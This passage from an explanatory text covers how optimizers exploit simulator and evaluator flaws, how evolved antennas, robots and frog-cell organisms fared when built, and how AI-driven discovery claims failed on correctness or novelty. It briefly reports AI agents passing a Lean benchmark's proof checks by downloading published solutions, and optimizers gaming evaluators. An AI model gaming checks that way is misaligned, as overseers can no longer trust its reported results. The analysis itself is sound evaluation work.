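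A built machine can't benefit from a bug in the simulator. Cheney's soft robots moved using energy that came from such a bug, and they would not have had that energy on a real floor. But building takes time and money, and the result can still be misleading.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of how well a design transfers to reality is a ratio:

transfer ratio = measured performance ÷ simulated performance

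Suppose an evolved robot travels 100 cm in simulation but only 40 cm when built. To interpret the shortfall, researchers can also build two robots that they designed by hand. If these also travel 40% as far as predicted, the simulator probably exaggerates something that affects every robot, such as the grip of the floor, and the evolved robot may still be the best. If the hand-designed robots instead reach 90% of their predicted distance, the evolved robot should have travelled about 90 cm, and the missing 50 cm needs an explanation specific to its design.

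Some of the shortfall may be due to the optimizer's curse, so the simulated figure should come from fresh runs.

Researchers can also ask whether the simulator puts designs in the right order. A simulator that gets every distance wrong is still useful for a search if it ranks the designs correctly. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of designs and *d* is the difference between a design's rank in simulation and its rank when built. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. With three designs, the orders match by chance one time in six, but with five, only one time in 120.

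A single exploit can greatly change this number. Suppose the best of five designs in simulation comes last when built, and the other four keep their order. The correlation is then 0, although the simulator ranked the four ordinary designs perfectly. Each design's result is therefore worth reporting along with the correlation. The designs should also cover a wide range of scores, because the top few in a search often score almost the same, and small measurement errors can then change their order.

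### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms to design the antennas, which were made of bent wire. They calculated how strongly each antenna would radiate in different directions and how much power it would reflect instead of sending out. The mission required the antennas to reflect less than 1% of the power at the transmitting frequency and less than 4% at the receiving frequency.

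NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how a team used two algorithms to evolve antennas and built the best one from each. While these were going through flight tests, the mission switched to a much lower orbit, so the antennas now also had to send some signal straight up. The team's design with four identical arms could not do this because its symmetry left a dead spot in that direction, so the team evolved antennas with a single arm.

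They also stopped the algorithm from using branching wires, which they had found hard to make accurately. At the transmitting frequency the wavelength is only 3.5 cm, so a bend that is 1 mm out of place is off by about 3% of a wavelength. A design that is hard to build accurately can therefore perform much worse when built than it did in simulation, even if the simulator has no flaws.

Within a month of the change, the team had built and tested two new prototypes, and the mission approved one of them, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. Tests in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes confirmed that it met the requirements. It launched on 22 March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

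A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, so the team could compare the evolved antenna with it. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, a pair with one of each kind was 80%, and two evolved antennas were 93%. Because these efficiencies were measured on real hardware, a flaw in the simulator can't explain the evolved antennas' advantage.

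The chamber test measured the antenna against the mission's requirements rather than against the simulation, so an antenna could radiate much less than predicted and still pass if the requirements were loose enough. Linden and colleagues did compare measurements with predictions for an antenna they evolved for a NASA relay satellite, and report that the laboratory results "correspond well with simulation".

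Antennas are much easier to simulate accurately than robots. The equations for radio waves are very well established, and a wire antenna has no moving parts. Robots have to push against the ground, and the friction and collisions involved are hard to simulate.

### Robots from a printer and organisms from frog cells

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack evolved simulated robots made of bars, motors and artificial neurons, then used automatic manufacturing to build the best movers. According to HPCwire (2000), the computer was given little more than the parts it could use and the physics of the environment. The designs could therefore be only as realistic as that physics, and building them was the first chance to find out what the simulation had left out. Automatic manufacturing also makes it easier to build several designs instead of one.

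Twenty years later, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved designs for tiny living machines. Each design was a cluster of blocks, some representing frog skin and others frog heart muscle, which contracts and relaxes. The algorithm searched for the clusters that travelled farthest in ten seconds.

The first designs failed to transfer. The team had simulated them on land and let evolution fine-tune the timing of each muscle block, which produced powerful bounding gaits. On average, the whole body was off the ground for 47% of each cycle. The real organisms lived in water, where they sank, and part of their underside always touched the dish.

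The team then simulated water by weakening gravity and adding drag. They also gave each muscle block a random timing that evolution could not adjust, so a design had to get its speed from its shape and muscle placement. The new designs touched the ground 93.3% of the time, up from 52.7%.

The researchers ran the algorithm 100 times, took the best design from each run, and put these through two filters before building anything. In the first, they repeatedly changed the timing of the muscles at random and ranked the designs by their average performance. The second removed designs that they could not build, including those with gaps in the body narrower than about 100 micrometres, or 12% of its length, which tended to close as the tissue contracted. It also removed designs that were more than half muscle, partly to leave room for other kinds of cells in future.

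The team built six copies of one design by layering heart tissue between pieces of skin tissue and carving the result by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire. Frog skin can grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that would have moved the organisms regardless of the design. The team suppressed the cilia so that only the heart muscle could produce movement.

The team compared 27 ten-minute trials of the organisms with 25 one-minute simulations. The organisms moved in the predicted direction more consistently than chance would explain (*P* < 0.01). The team then turned the simulated design and the organisms upside down. This greatly reduced the distance travelled in simulation, and did the same in another 22 trials with the organisms (*P* < 0.0001).

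The upside-down trials are the more convincing evidence. They used the same tissue in the same kind of dish, so if the organisms had been drifting with the water or twitching aimlessly, they should have travelled about as far either way up. But the two comparisons test only direction and the effect of turning over, so a design could pass both while moving much more slowly than predicted. The many trials also came from only six organisms, all copies of one design, and Kriegman and colleagues claim successful transfer only for "at least one design".

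Reality was easier than the simulation in one respect. The simulated muscle blocks contracted at random times, but the real heart cells spontaneously coordinated their contractions, which helped the organisms move. The real game of Doom was likewise easier than the simulated one for controllers trained in its most erratic copies.

Physical experiments supported some of the team's other results more than others. In simulation, two organisms sometimes collided, stuck together and circled each other before separating, and real organisms did the same. Moving organisms gathered loose particles into piles, both in simulation and in the dish. One design carried objects in a pouch, but only in simulation. The team built a body with a hole through it, but without the muscle needed to move.

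### Hiding unreliable details with noise

Kriegman's team added random timing because earlier work had suggested that designs transfer better if they tolerate noise in simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, a paper from the 1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the effect of noise using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator from the results. They then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or find a lamp, with no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount.

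With two tasks, three noise levels and five runs of each combination, they had 30 networks to test on the real robot. They gave each one a mark out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average marks were:

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Averaged over both tasks, the measured noise level scored 2.0 points higher than no noise, a difference of nearly three standard errors. That is fairly clear for such a small experiment, although the marking was subjective and the researchers did it themselves.

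Noise makes a simulator's flaw unreliable. In the sum *S* = *V* + *F* + *E*, a fixed quirk of the simulator gives a candidate the same bonus *F* in every trial. If the quirk varies at random, it raises the candidate's score in some trials and lowers it in others. A candidate that doesn't rely on the quirk will then score better on average.

One network that evolved without noise avoided obstacles in simulation by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took the robot round and round the arena and earned a high score. The real robot never turned by exactly the same amount twice, so it drifted off this route. Because the network ignored the sensors on one side, the robot then hit things.

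Evolution can also exploit too much noise in a simulation. One lamp-seeking network evolved at the double noise level used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor received enough light to drive its wheel. In simulation, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

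Jakobi later developed the idea into a method called minimal simulation. The researcher first defines the desired behaviour and lists the real-world features the behaviour depends on. The simulator includes only a rough model of those features and of how they affect the robot's sensors. Everything else in the simulator changes at random from trial to trial, so no candidate can rely on it. The modelled features also vary a little, enough to cover the model's errors. The researcher scores each candidate over enough trials that only a consistently good one can get a high score.

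Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, applied this method to a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. Predicting what happens when legs collide or the belly drags on the floor is very difficult, so he made his simulator accurate only for good walking and had the scoring rule penalize robots that were unstable or touched the ground with their bellies. The simulator was so simple that he didn't need to add any random variation.

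A run of about 3,500 generations simulated more than 11 weeks of walking in 14 hours, over 130 times faster than using the real robot. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers made the real robot walk, turn away from objects and back off after a collision. He could not measure how closely the legs followed the simulation, because the robot had no sensors to record their positions. He also says that the definition of satisfactory walking was loose enough to allow a jerkier or faster gait. In early runs, a bug applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, but the resulting controllers still worked on the robot.

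Jakobi acknowledges that the method requires knowing in advance which parts of the physics a successful solution will use. That makes it poorly suited to finding surprising solutions. Cully's robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Jakobi's simulator penalized any contact between body and ground, so it would have discouraged such a gait whether or not it worked on a real robot. Similarly, if a researcher adds noise to randomize a feature that seems irrelevant, evolution can't discover a good use for it.

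### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Another approach uses real trials to find out which designs the simulator predicts well. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, give the optimizer this information through a transferability function, which takes a description of a candidate, such as how a robot moves, and returns a score estimating how well the simulation matches reality.

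Nobody can calculate this function directly, so researchers try a few candidates on the real robot, measure how much each result differs from the simulation, and train a model to predict how closely the other candidates would match. The optimizer then looks for candidates with both a high simulated score and high predicted transferability. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues used this approach in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* on a small humanoid robot called DARwIn-OP, together with several other goals that they tested only in simulation.

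The search needs to optimize both simulated performance and transferability. Optimizing performance alone could produce an exploit, and optimizing transferability alone could produce a robot that stands still, since it would match its simulation perfectly. Optimizing both gives the researcher a range of compromises. For example, one gait might travel 100 cm in simulation but may not transfer, while another might travel only 60 cm but probably will.

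Unlike Jakobi's method, this one doesn't require anyone to guess which parts of the simulator are unreliable. If bounding gaits keep failing on the real robot, the model can learn to give them low scores without any explanation of why they fail. But the simulator stays unchanged. Kriegman's team used their failed designs to correct the simulator, which took more thought but let the next search explore more realistic movements.

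The learned model is also an evaluator, so an optimizer can exploit it. A candidate may get a high transferability score because the model is wrong about that kind of movement, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers exploited errors in their learned copy of Doom. Testing the most promising candidates on the robot and adding the results to the model should correct many of these errors. A model that penalizes every mismatch will also steer the search away from designs that work better in reality than in simulation, and some of those could be genuine discoveries.

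Because real trials guide this search, the final design needs fresh ones, preferably on a second robot or a different floor.

### A controller that worked but strained the machine

The Lausanne tokamak controller also passed its physical test. According to Dharna and colleagues, the physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them, but the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds in the real reactor. So the gap between simulation and reality was small for the quantity the team had scored.

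But the score left out the mechanical strain from using coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists worried that the strain would eventually break the machine. A two-second run could not have ruled that out, because such damage can build up over hundreds of runs that all look successful.

A physical test should therefore measure more than the score. Measuring forces, temperatures, currents and wear can reveal drawbacks that nobody thought to include in the simulation. It also helps to show the machine's operators which parts a controller will use before a test, because some designs are dangerous to run even once.

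The retrained controller worked without those coils, so the strain had not been a necessary price for success.

### Bad copies, helpful laboratories and small samples

A built design may fail because it was built incorrectly. If an evolved antenna is made with a bend in the wrong place, its poor performance is little evidence against the design. Researchers can check for this by measuring the finished object and putting its actual dimensions back into the simulator. If the simulator now predicts the poor result, the problem was in the manufacturing. If it still predicts a good one, the error is more likely in the simulator.

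Building several copies also helps researchers tell a bad copy from a bad design. If five of six copies work, the sixth is probably a bad copy. If all six fail in the same way, the design or the simulator is probably wrong, although a manufacturing method can make the same mistake every time. For example, frog tissue that always closes narrow gaps would ruin every copy of a design that needed one. Building an ordinary design by the same method would reveal some of these problems.

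A successful test can be just as misleading, because a real laboratory is also an evaluator and a design may depend on something in it, as some evolved circuits did. If Kriegman's team had not suppressed the cilia on their organisms, the cilia could have moved the organisms regardless of the design. The best protection is for someone else to build the design again in another laboratory, with new materials and different equipment.

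Cost is harder to get around, because it usually limits the test to a few designs, and researchers pick the most promising ones. From 100 evolved designs, Kriegman's team chose one, partly for its tolerance of noise, to compare in detail with its simulation. Its success is weak evidence about the other 99. It also can't show that the noise filter works, because that would require building some designs that the filter had ranked low and seeing whether they failed more often.

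Even if the team had picked the design at random, one success out of one would be weak evidence about the rest, because a random pick would still succeed 5% of the time if only 5% of the designs could transfer. Ten successes out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen less than 5% of the time if fewer than 74% of the designs could transfer. But to test ten designs with six copies of each, the team would have had to carve 60 organisms by hand.

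## Scientific claims undone by flawed evaluation or false novelty

Building a design shows whether it works, but someone who announces a scientific discovery is claiming more. The claim can fail because the result is wrong, because it answers a different question than the one people were asking, or because someone had already found it.

Different checks catch these failures. Researchers test whether a result is correct by repeating the measurement or calculation, preferably by another method. They also check whether it answers the question as it stood before the search began. To find out whether it is new, they search the literature and ask specialists, and if a trained model produced the result, they also search its training data. A result can pass two of these checks and fail the third. The AI CUDA Engineer's fastest kernels, for instance, would have been useful and new if they had been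 correct.

### The A-Lab's new compounds

At the end of November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. It had attempted 58, according to Chemistry World (2024).

The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded each product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target, classified the synthesis as a success or failure, and changed the recipe after a failure. The A-Lab was therefore an optimizer that used this software as its evaluator.

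Soon after the paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that it had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, offered to work with him on a fuller analysis, which they posted about six weeks after the original paper appeared. The published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

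They examined all 43 products that the A-Lab team claimed, including two made with human help. The team had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 successes:

| Error | Successes affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
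| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Many samples had more than one error. A very bad fit leaves it uncertain what the lab made. In the eight samples with a substituted structure, the team tried to make one compound but compared the product with another, so even a good fit would not show that they had made the target. The last two errors concern novelty, and the third was by far the most common.

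### Known compounds that looked new

In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms occupy alternating positions. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the potassium atoms occupy sodium positions at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and it is very common. But calculations are much easier if every element has its own positions, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures.

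The A-Lab team counted a target as new if the Materials Project marked it as theoretical, meaning it was missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. That test can fail if chemists already know the compound in a disordered form. Leeman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were already known in a disordered form.

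Diffraction can often distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of a compound. In 1995, chemists reported a disordered compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen. The A-Lab's target had the same formula, but with the magnesium and nickel ordered. One diffraction peak should be 33% as high as the tallest if these two metals are mixed at random, and 59% as high if they are ordered. The A-Lab's model of the ordered compound predicted a much higher peak than was measured, which is good evidence that the metals were mixed.

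Another target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the peak wasn't there. The size of the crystal's repeating unit provides a second check. It is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures of the two it changes almost in proportion to the amount of nickel. With three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, it should be about

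4.214 − ¼ × (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 4.203 ångströms

The A-Lab's own structure file also gives 4.203. The robots had apparently made an ordinary mixture of two oxides in the recipe's proportions. Chemists have studied such mixtures as catalysts for years.

For some targets, X-rays cannot show whether a product is the new ordered compound or a known disordered one. Five targets contained lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns, partly because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. A product that matched the new compound perfectly would therefore match the old one just as well.

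Leeman and colleagues trace the problem to software that checked whether the diffraction pattern fitted the target, but not whether a known compound fitted equally well. The team could have exposed this with a null solution before the robots started work, by giving the software patterns from known disordered compounds and seeing whether it reported new ones.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which limits their reanalysis, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But a team that claims a new material has to show that known materials cannot explain the evidence, so a plausible known alternative is enough to put the claim in doubt.

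Ceder replied to Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023, with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair point, since the robots did plan and carry out hundreds of experiments, but it doesn't support the claim that the products were new. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the paper later received a correction.

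Three compounds would have been new if other chemists had not reported them between the date of the ICSD snapshot used for the predictions and the publication of the A-Lab paper. The predictions were right, although the A-Lab's analysis of two of the three had a very bad fit.

### GNoME's 384,870 candidates

The A-Lab paper appeared alongside one from Google DeepMind about GNoME, a system that proposes crystals using deep learning and estimates whether they are stable using quantum-mechanical calculations. DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were stable enough to be promising. It called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

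The full list of 384,870 stable structures is too long to inspect by hand, so for *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples. They read the first 250 entries in a smaller public archive, then picked ten at random from the full list. For each of the ten, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). Although the sample is small, ten matches out of ten is good evidence that most of the list has known counterparts.

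Many of the entries, like the A-Lab's targets, wrongly treated disordered crystals as ordered. One contained terbium and samarium, two metals whose ions have the same charge and almost the same size. GNoME gave each metal its own positions, although in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix. Its calculations describe crystals at absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours mixing at the temperatures where chemists make such compounds.

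Cheetham and Seshadri also tested the list as a whole. Putting similar atoms in separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical, so a list full of false order should contain too many low-symmetry crystals. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which together cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it covers 1% of known structures.

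An unusual distribution alone would be weak evidence, because genuinely new crystals might differ from old ones. It is more convincing here because the calculations are known to favour order and the individual entries show the same fault.

Some entries are of little use even if they are correct and new. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 41,667 compounds, about 11% of the list, that contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. These compounds may be stable, but DeepMind had advertised materials that "could power future technologies".

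In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said that it stood by all its claims and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures.

The hundreds of successful independent syntheses are substantial evidence that many of the predictions are correct, and Cheetham and Seshadri themselves call the overall compositions credible. They and DeepMind disagree mainly about what counts as new. DeepMind counts a known structure with different elements as a new compound, while Cheetham and Seshadri want more than a trivial extension of something familiar. Leeman and colleagues suggest that anyone who claims a new material should say how it relates to known ones and what distinguishes it. That would at least have made this disagreement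 clear earlier.

### A compound from the training data

In 2025 Microsoft presented MatterGen, a generative model that proposes new crystals. As a proof of concept, the team used MatterGen to predict a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, and had it made in the laboratory. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions.

Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist in Berlin, reanalysed the crystal structure. He reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. His analysis appeared in a journal in April 2026, the year after Microsoft's announcement.

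Synthesis could not have caught this error, because the laboratory did make a real compound, and a known compound is, if anything, easier to make than an unknown one. Searching the training data for exactly the predicted structure might also have missed the match, because the prediction was ordered and the known compound was disordered. To find such matches, researchers need to compare structures while treating chemically similar atoms as interchangeable. Cheetham and Seshadri did this by hand for their ten GNoME crystals.

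A result from the training data is also poor evidence of what the model can do. MatterGen was supposed to find unknown compounds, but its main example showed only that it could reproduce one from its training data. Its other proposals may be new, but each one has to be checked.

### The pattern around an enzyme

A similar dispute broke out much faster in September 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where AI agents read the literature and propose ideas, and human scientists run the experiments. In 21 hours, 950 agents flagged a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before, and compared it with the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

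By the end of that weekend, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had said his team had already found this pattern. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), he often discussed his work with Claude, Anthropic's model, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned of it from those conversations. Anthropic denies this.

Sometimes only specialists can check whether a finding is new. If it already sits in a laboratory's unpublished notes, a literature search won't find it, and specialists can test the claim of novelty only after it is announced.

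Other biologists accepted that the pattern exists but objected that a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy to find, and that the real discovery is what the system does. In their view, finding the pattern was a smaller result than the comparison with CRISPR suggested. Further experiments could determine what the pattern does, regardless of who saw it first.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

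In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open math problems posed by Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, explained that GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. His site had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

The solutions were correct and answered the right questions, so neither a referee nor a proof checker would have found anything wrong with them. Bloom objected only to the claim that they were new, and he could do so quickly because he knew exactly what "open" meant on his own site.

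Finding the papers was still useful. A solution can go unnoticed for decades if its author didn't mention Erdős or worked in a field with a different vocabulary. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a report from the following month by OpenAI and outside scientists, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) write that one of the model's strengths is that it can search for a concept without knowing the words an author used for it. They put some of their work on Erdős problems in a chapter on literature search and some in a chapter on new results.

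Lists of open problems are generally unreliable. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 problems from 62 sources in October 2026 and labelled 46% of them "unassessed", mostly because the source did not indicate whether the problem was still open. Even its "open" label records only what a source claimed on a certain date. A search that starts from such a list will sometimes solve a problem that somebody has already solved.

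### Finding a result again without looking it up

A system that works out a known result for itself has shown more ability than one that finds it in a paper, although neither result is new. Telling which happened takes some investigation.

Sébastien Bubeck tried this with a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be if each must lower the function by no more than the step before. The limit depends on *L*, a measure of how quickly the slope can change. The first version of the paper proved that steps up to 1/*L* always meet this condition and that steps above 1.75/*L* sometimes don't. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/*L* meet it.

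Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 18 minutes, it produced a proof for steps up to 1.5/*L*, which he checked and found correct. He had three reasons to think that it hadn't copied the answer: the paper was too recent to be in the training data, the record of the model's reasoning showed no web search, and the proof used a different argument from the published one. Its bound was also weaker than the published one, which would be odd for a copy.

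This result was a correct but partial answer, and it was already out of date. Bubeck presented it as a test of the model, not as a discovery, so he had nothing to retract.

In another case from the same report, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial ones. After first working through the simpler case of empty space, it found the right ones. Lupsasca recognized the first answer as wrong because he had recently worked out the symmetries himself, but he might have accepted a similar error on an unsolved problem.

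### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can settle correctness more firmly than chemists can. They write the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and unreadable.

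Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *From Solvers to Research* that people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question and that the result is new.

Mistakes in the translation can be hard to see. If someone wants to prove that every number with a certain property is even, but accidentally defines the property so that no number has it, the formal statement is true because there can be no counterexample, and the kernel will accept a very short proof. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A formula that relies on ordinary subtraction can therefore change its meaning without causing an error message.

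The proof checker's kernel is sound, but the evaluator also includes the theorem statement, which people or language models wrote. A badly stated theorem is often easier to prove than the intended one, so an optimizer that searches for proofs will find flaws in the statement as readily as AlphaEvolve found gaps in its verifiers.

Yao and colleagues checked for misstated problems when they built a benchmark of 200 research problems in Lean. They ran standard automatic proof methods on every statement, and none could prove or refute any of them. This check works like a null solution, because a research problem that a routine method can solve is probably misstated. Two AI reviewers then examined each statement, one comparing it with the original source and the other looking for faults in the Lean code. After up to two rounds of repairs, both reviewers passed 139 of the 200 without reservation,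 and only minor issues remained in the rest. However, AI reviewers may share blind spots with the systems that the benchmark is meant to test.

Yes-or-no questions needed a special form, in which the solver fills in an answer and proves that it is equivalent to the statement in question. The answer has to be restricted to "true" or "false". Otherwise, a solver can fill in the statement itself, which is trivially equivalent to itself.

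### Correct proofs that agents had looked up

The same benchmark shows that a proof checker can reveal little about novelty. It includes 110 problems that mathematicians had posed publicly and that remained open into 2026 but have since been solved. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents a selection of 50 problems, 40 of which had been solved, and accepted only proofs that passed two independent checkers.

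The agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 problems without outside material. With access to the live web, they solved up to 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. The checkers accepted the proofs in both cases because they were correct, so someone who saw only the verdicts would have concluded that web access made the best agents several times better at mathematics.

This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the answers reaches the system under test. Removing web access doesn't fully prevent it. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same company may have learned from that work, even if its training data officially ends before the solution came out. Yao and colleagues therefore decide separately for each model which of these problems to exclude.

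When they reviewed an earlier version of their own list, which had 90 problems, they removed two that they had counted as newly solved. The answer to one was already in the literature, and the claimed solution to the other had been refuted. They also found that four problems listed as open had been solved during 2026.

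## Genuine results first taken for errors

The announcements of the A-Lab's compounds and the Erdős solutions were overstated. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a genuine discovery as an exploit or a bug. Several good results were nearly dismissed this way, but they survived because someone tested them on every possible case, figured out how they worked, or saw them succeed in use.

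### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In late 2013, Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna spent weeks trying to design an experiment that would entangle three photons in a particular way. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measuring one fixes what the others will show. When the team failed, Krenn wrote Melvin, a program that assembled virtual experiments at random from the laboratory's equipment and calculated the resulting state of the photons. Melvin found a design within hours, and *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that the design worked on a real optical bench.

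Krenn also had Melvin look for as many kinds of complex entanglement as it could find. Each virtual experiment started with two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Krenn compares the dimensions to colours, with both photons red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so he took nine dimensions as the limit.

*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that Melvin found 21 kinds of entanglement in about 50,000 hours of processor time. Twenty stayed within the limit, but the other reached ten dimensions. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* quotes Krenn's first reaction: "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

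The limit was wrong because Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair of photons. Four photons can also appear if one crystal fires twice and the other not at all. Melvin had placed the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light paths and recombines them, so that the photons' paths overlapped. All three histories (one pair from each crystal, two from the first, or two from the second) could then send photons to the same detectors, with no record of which had happened. In quantum mechanics, indistinguishable histories combine into a single state. The double firings added possibilities that one pair from each crystal could not produce, bringing the total to ten.

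Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, traced the trick to a 1991 experiment by Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel. In that experiment, two crystals could each emit a photon pair, and one path from the first crystal overlapped with one from the second. Nothing about a photon in the shared path showed which crystal had emitted it, so its partner was in both of the remaining paths at once.

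Zeilinger's own group had overlapped both paths in 1994. If each crystal alone emits 1,000 pairs a second and nothing reveals which one a pair came from, the waves add before anyone counts photons. The combined rate then varies between (1 + 1)² × 1,000 = 4,000 and (1 − 1)² × 1,000 = 0, depending on how the waves line up, instead of staying at the expected 2,000.

The 2020 paper says that its authors did not know of the 1991 technique before Melvin used it. That is believable of Krenn, who says the same of himself, but harder to believe of Zeilinger, given his 1994 experiment. Either way, nobody had given Melvin the technique, only a toolbox of the parts needed to assemble it.

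### From one odd result to a general method

The team accepted the ten-dimensional state as genuine once they could explain it, and they then used Melvin to simplify the explanation. In *Entanglement by Path Identity*, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe letting the program overlap the paths of several crystals but taking away its beam splitters. It still found highly entangled states. They then restricted it to polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, with only two options per photon. The resulting solutions were simple enough for the team to see the basic idea.

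One of the paper's examples uses four crystals and four detectors, *a* to *d*. Two crystals emit horizontally polarized pairs, one towards *a* and *c* and the other towards *b* and *d*. The other two emit vertically polarized pairs, towards *a* and *b* and towards *c* and *d*. The experimenters set the laser so that two pairs appear at a time, and keep only the events in which every detector receives one photon. If the *ac* and *cd* crystals fire, *c* gets two photons and *b* gets none, so that event does not count. Only two combinations do count: both horizontal crystals or both vertical ones. Since nothing records which combination occurred, the four photons are in the state

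(|*HHHH*⟩ + |*VVVV*⟩) ÷ √2

They are entangled, although none of the crystals emitted an entangled pair.

This way of counting led to graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four pair sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. He looked the numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, where they matched a sequence about graphs. If each detector is a point and each crystal a line, an event that counts is a set of lines touching every point exactly once, called a perfect matching. *Quantum Experiments and Graphs* (2017) shows that each term in the quantum state corresponds to one perfect matching.

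The correspondence also gives physicists better-founded limits than Krenn's nine. Four points have only three perfect matchings (*ac* with *bd*, *ab* with *cd*, and *ad* with *bc*), so this kind of set-up can make four photons agree in at most three ways. Mathematicians are still working on questions the link raised, as in *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026).

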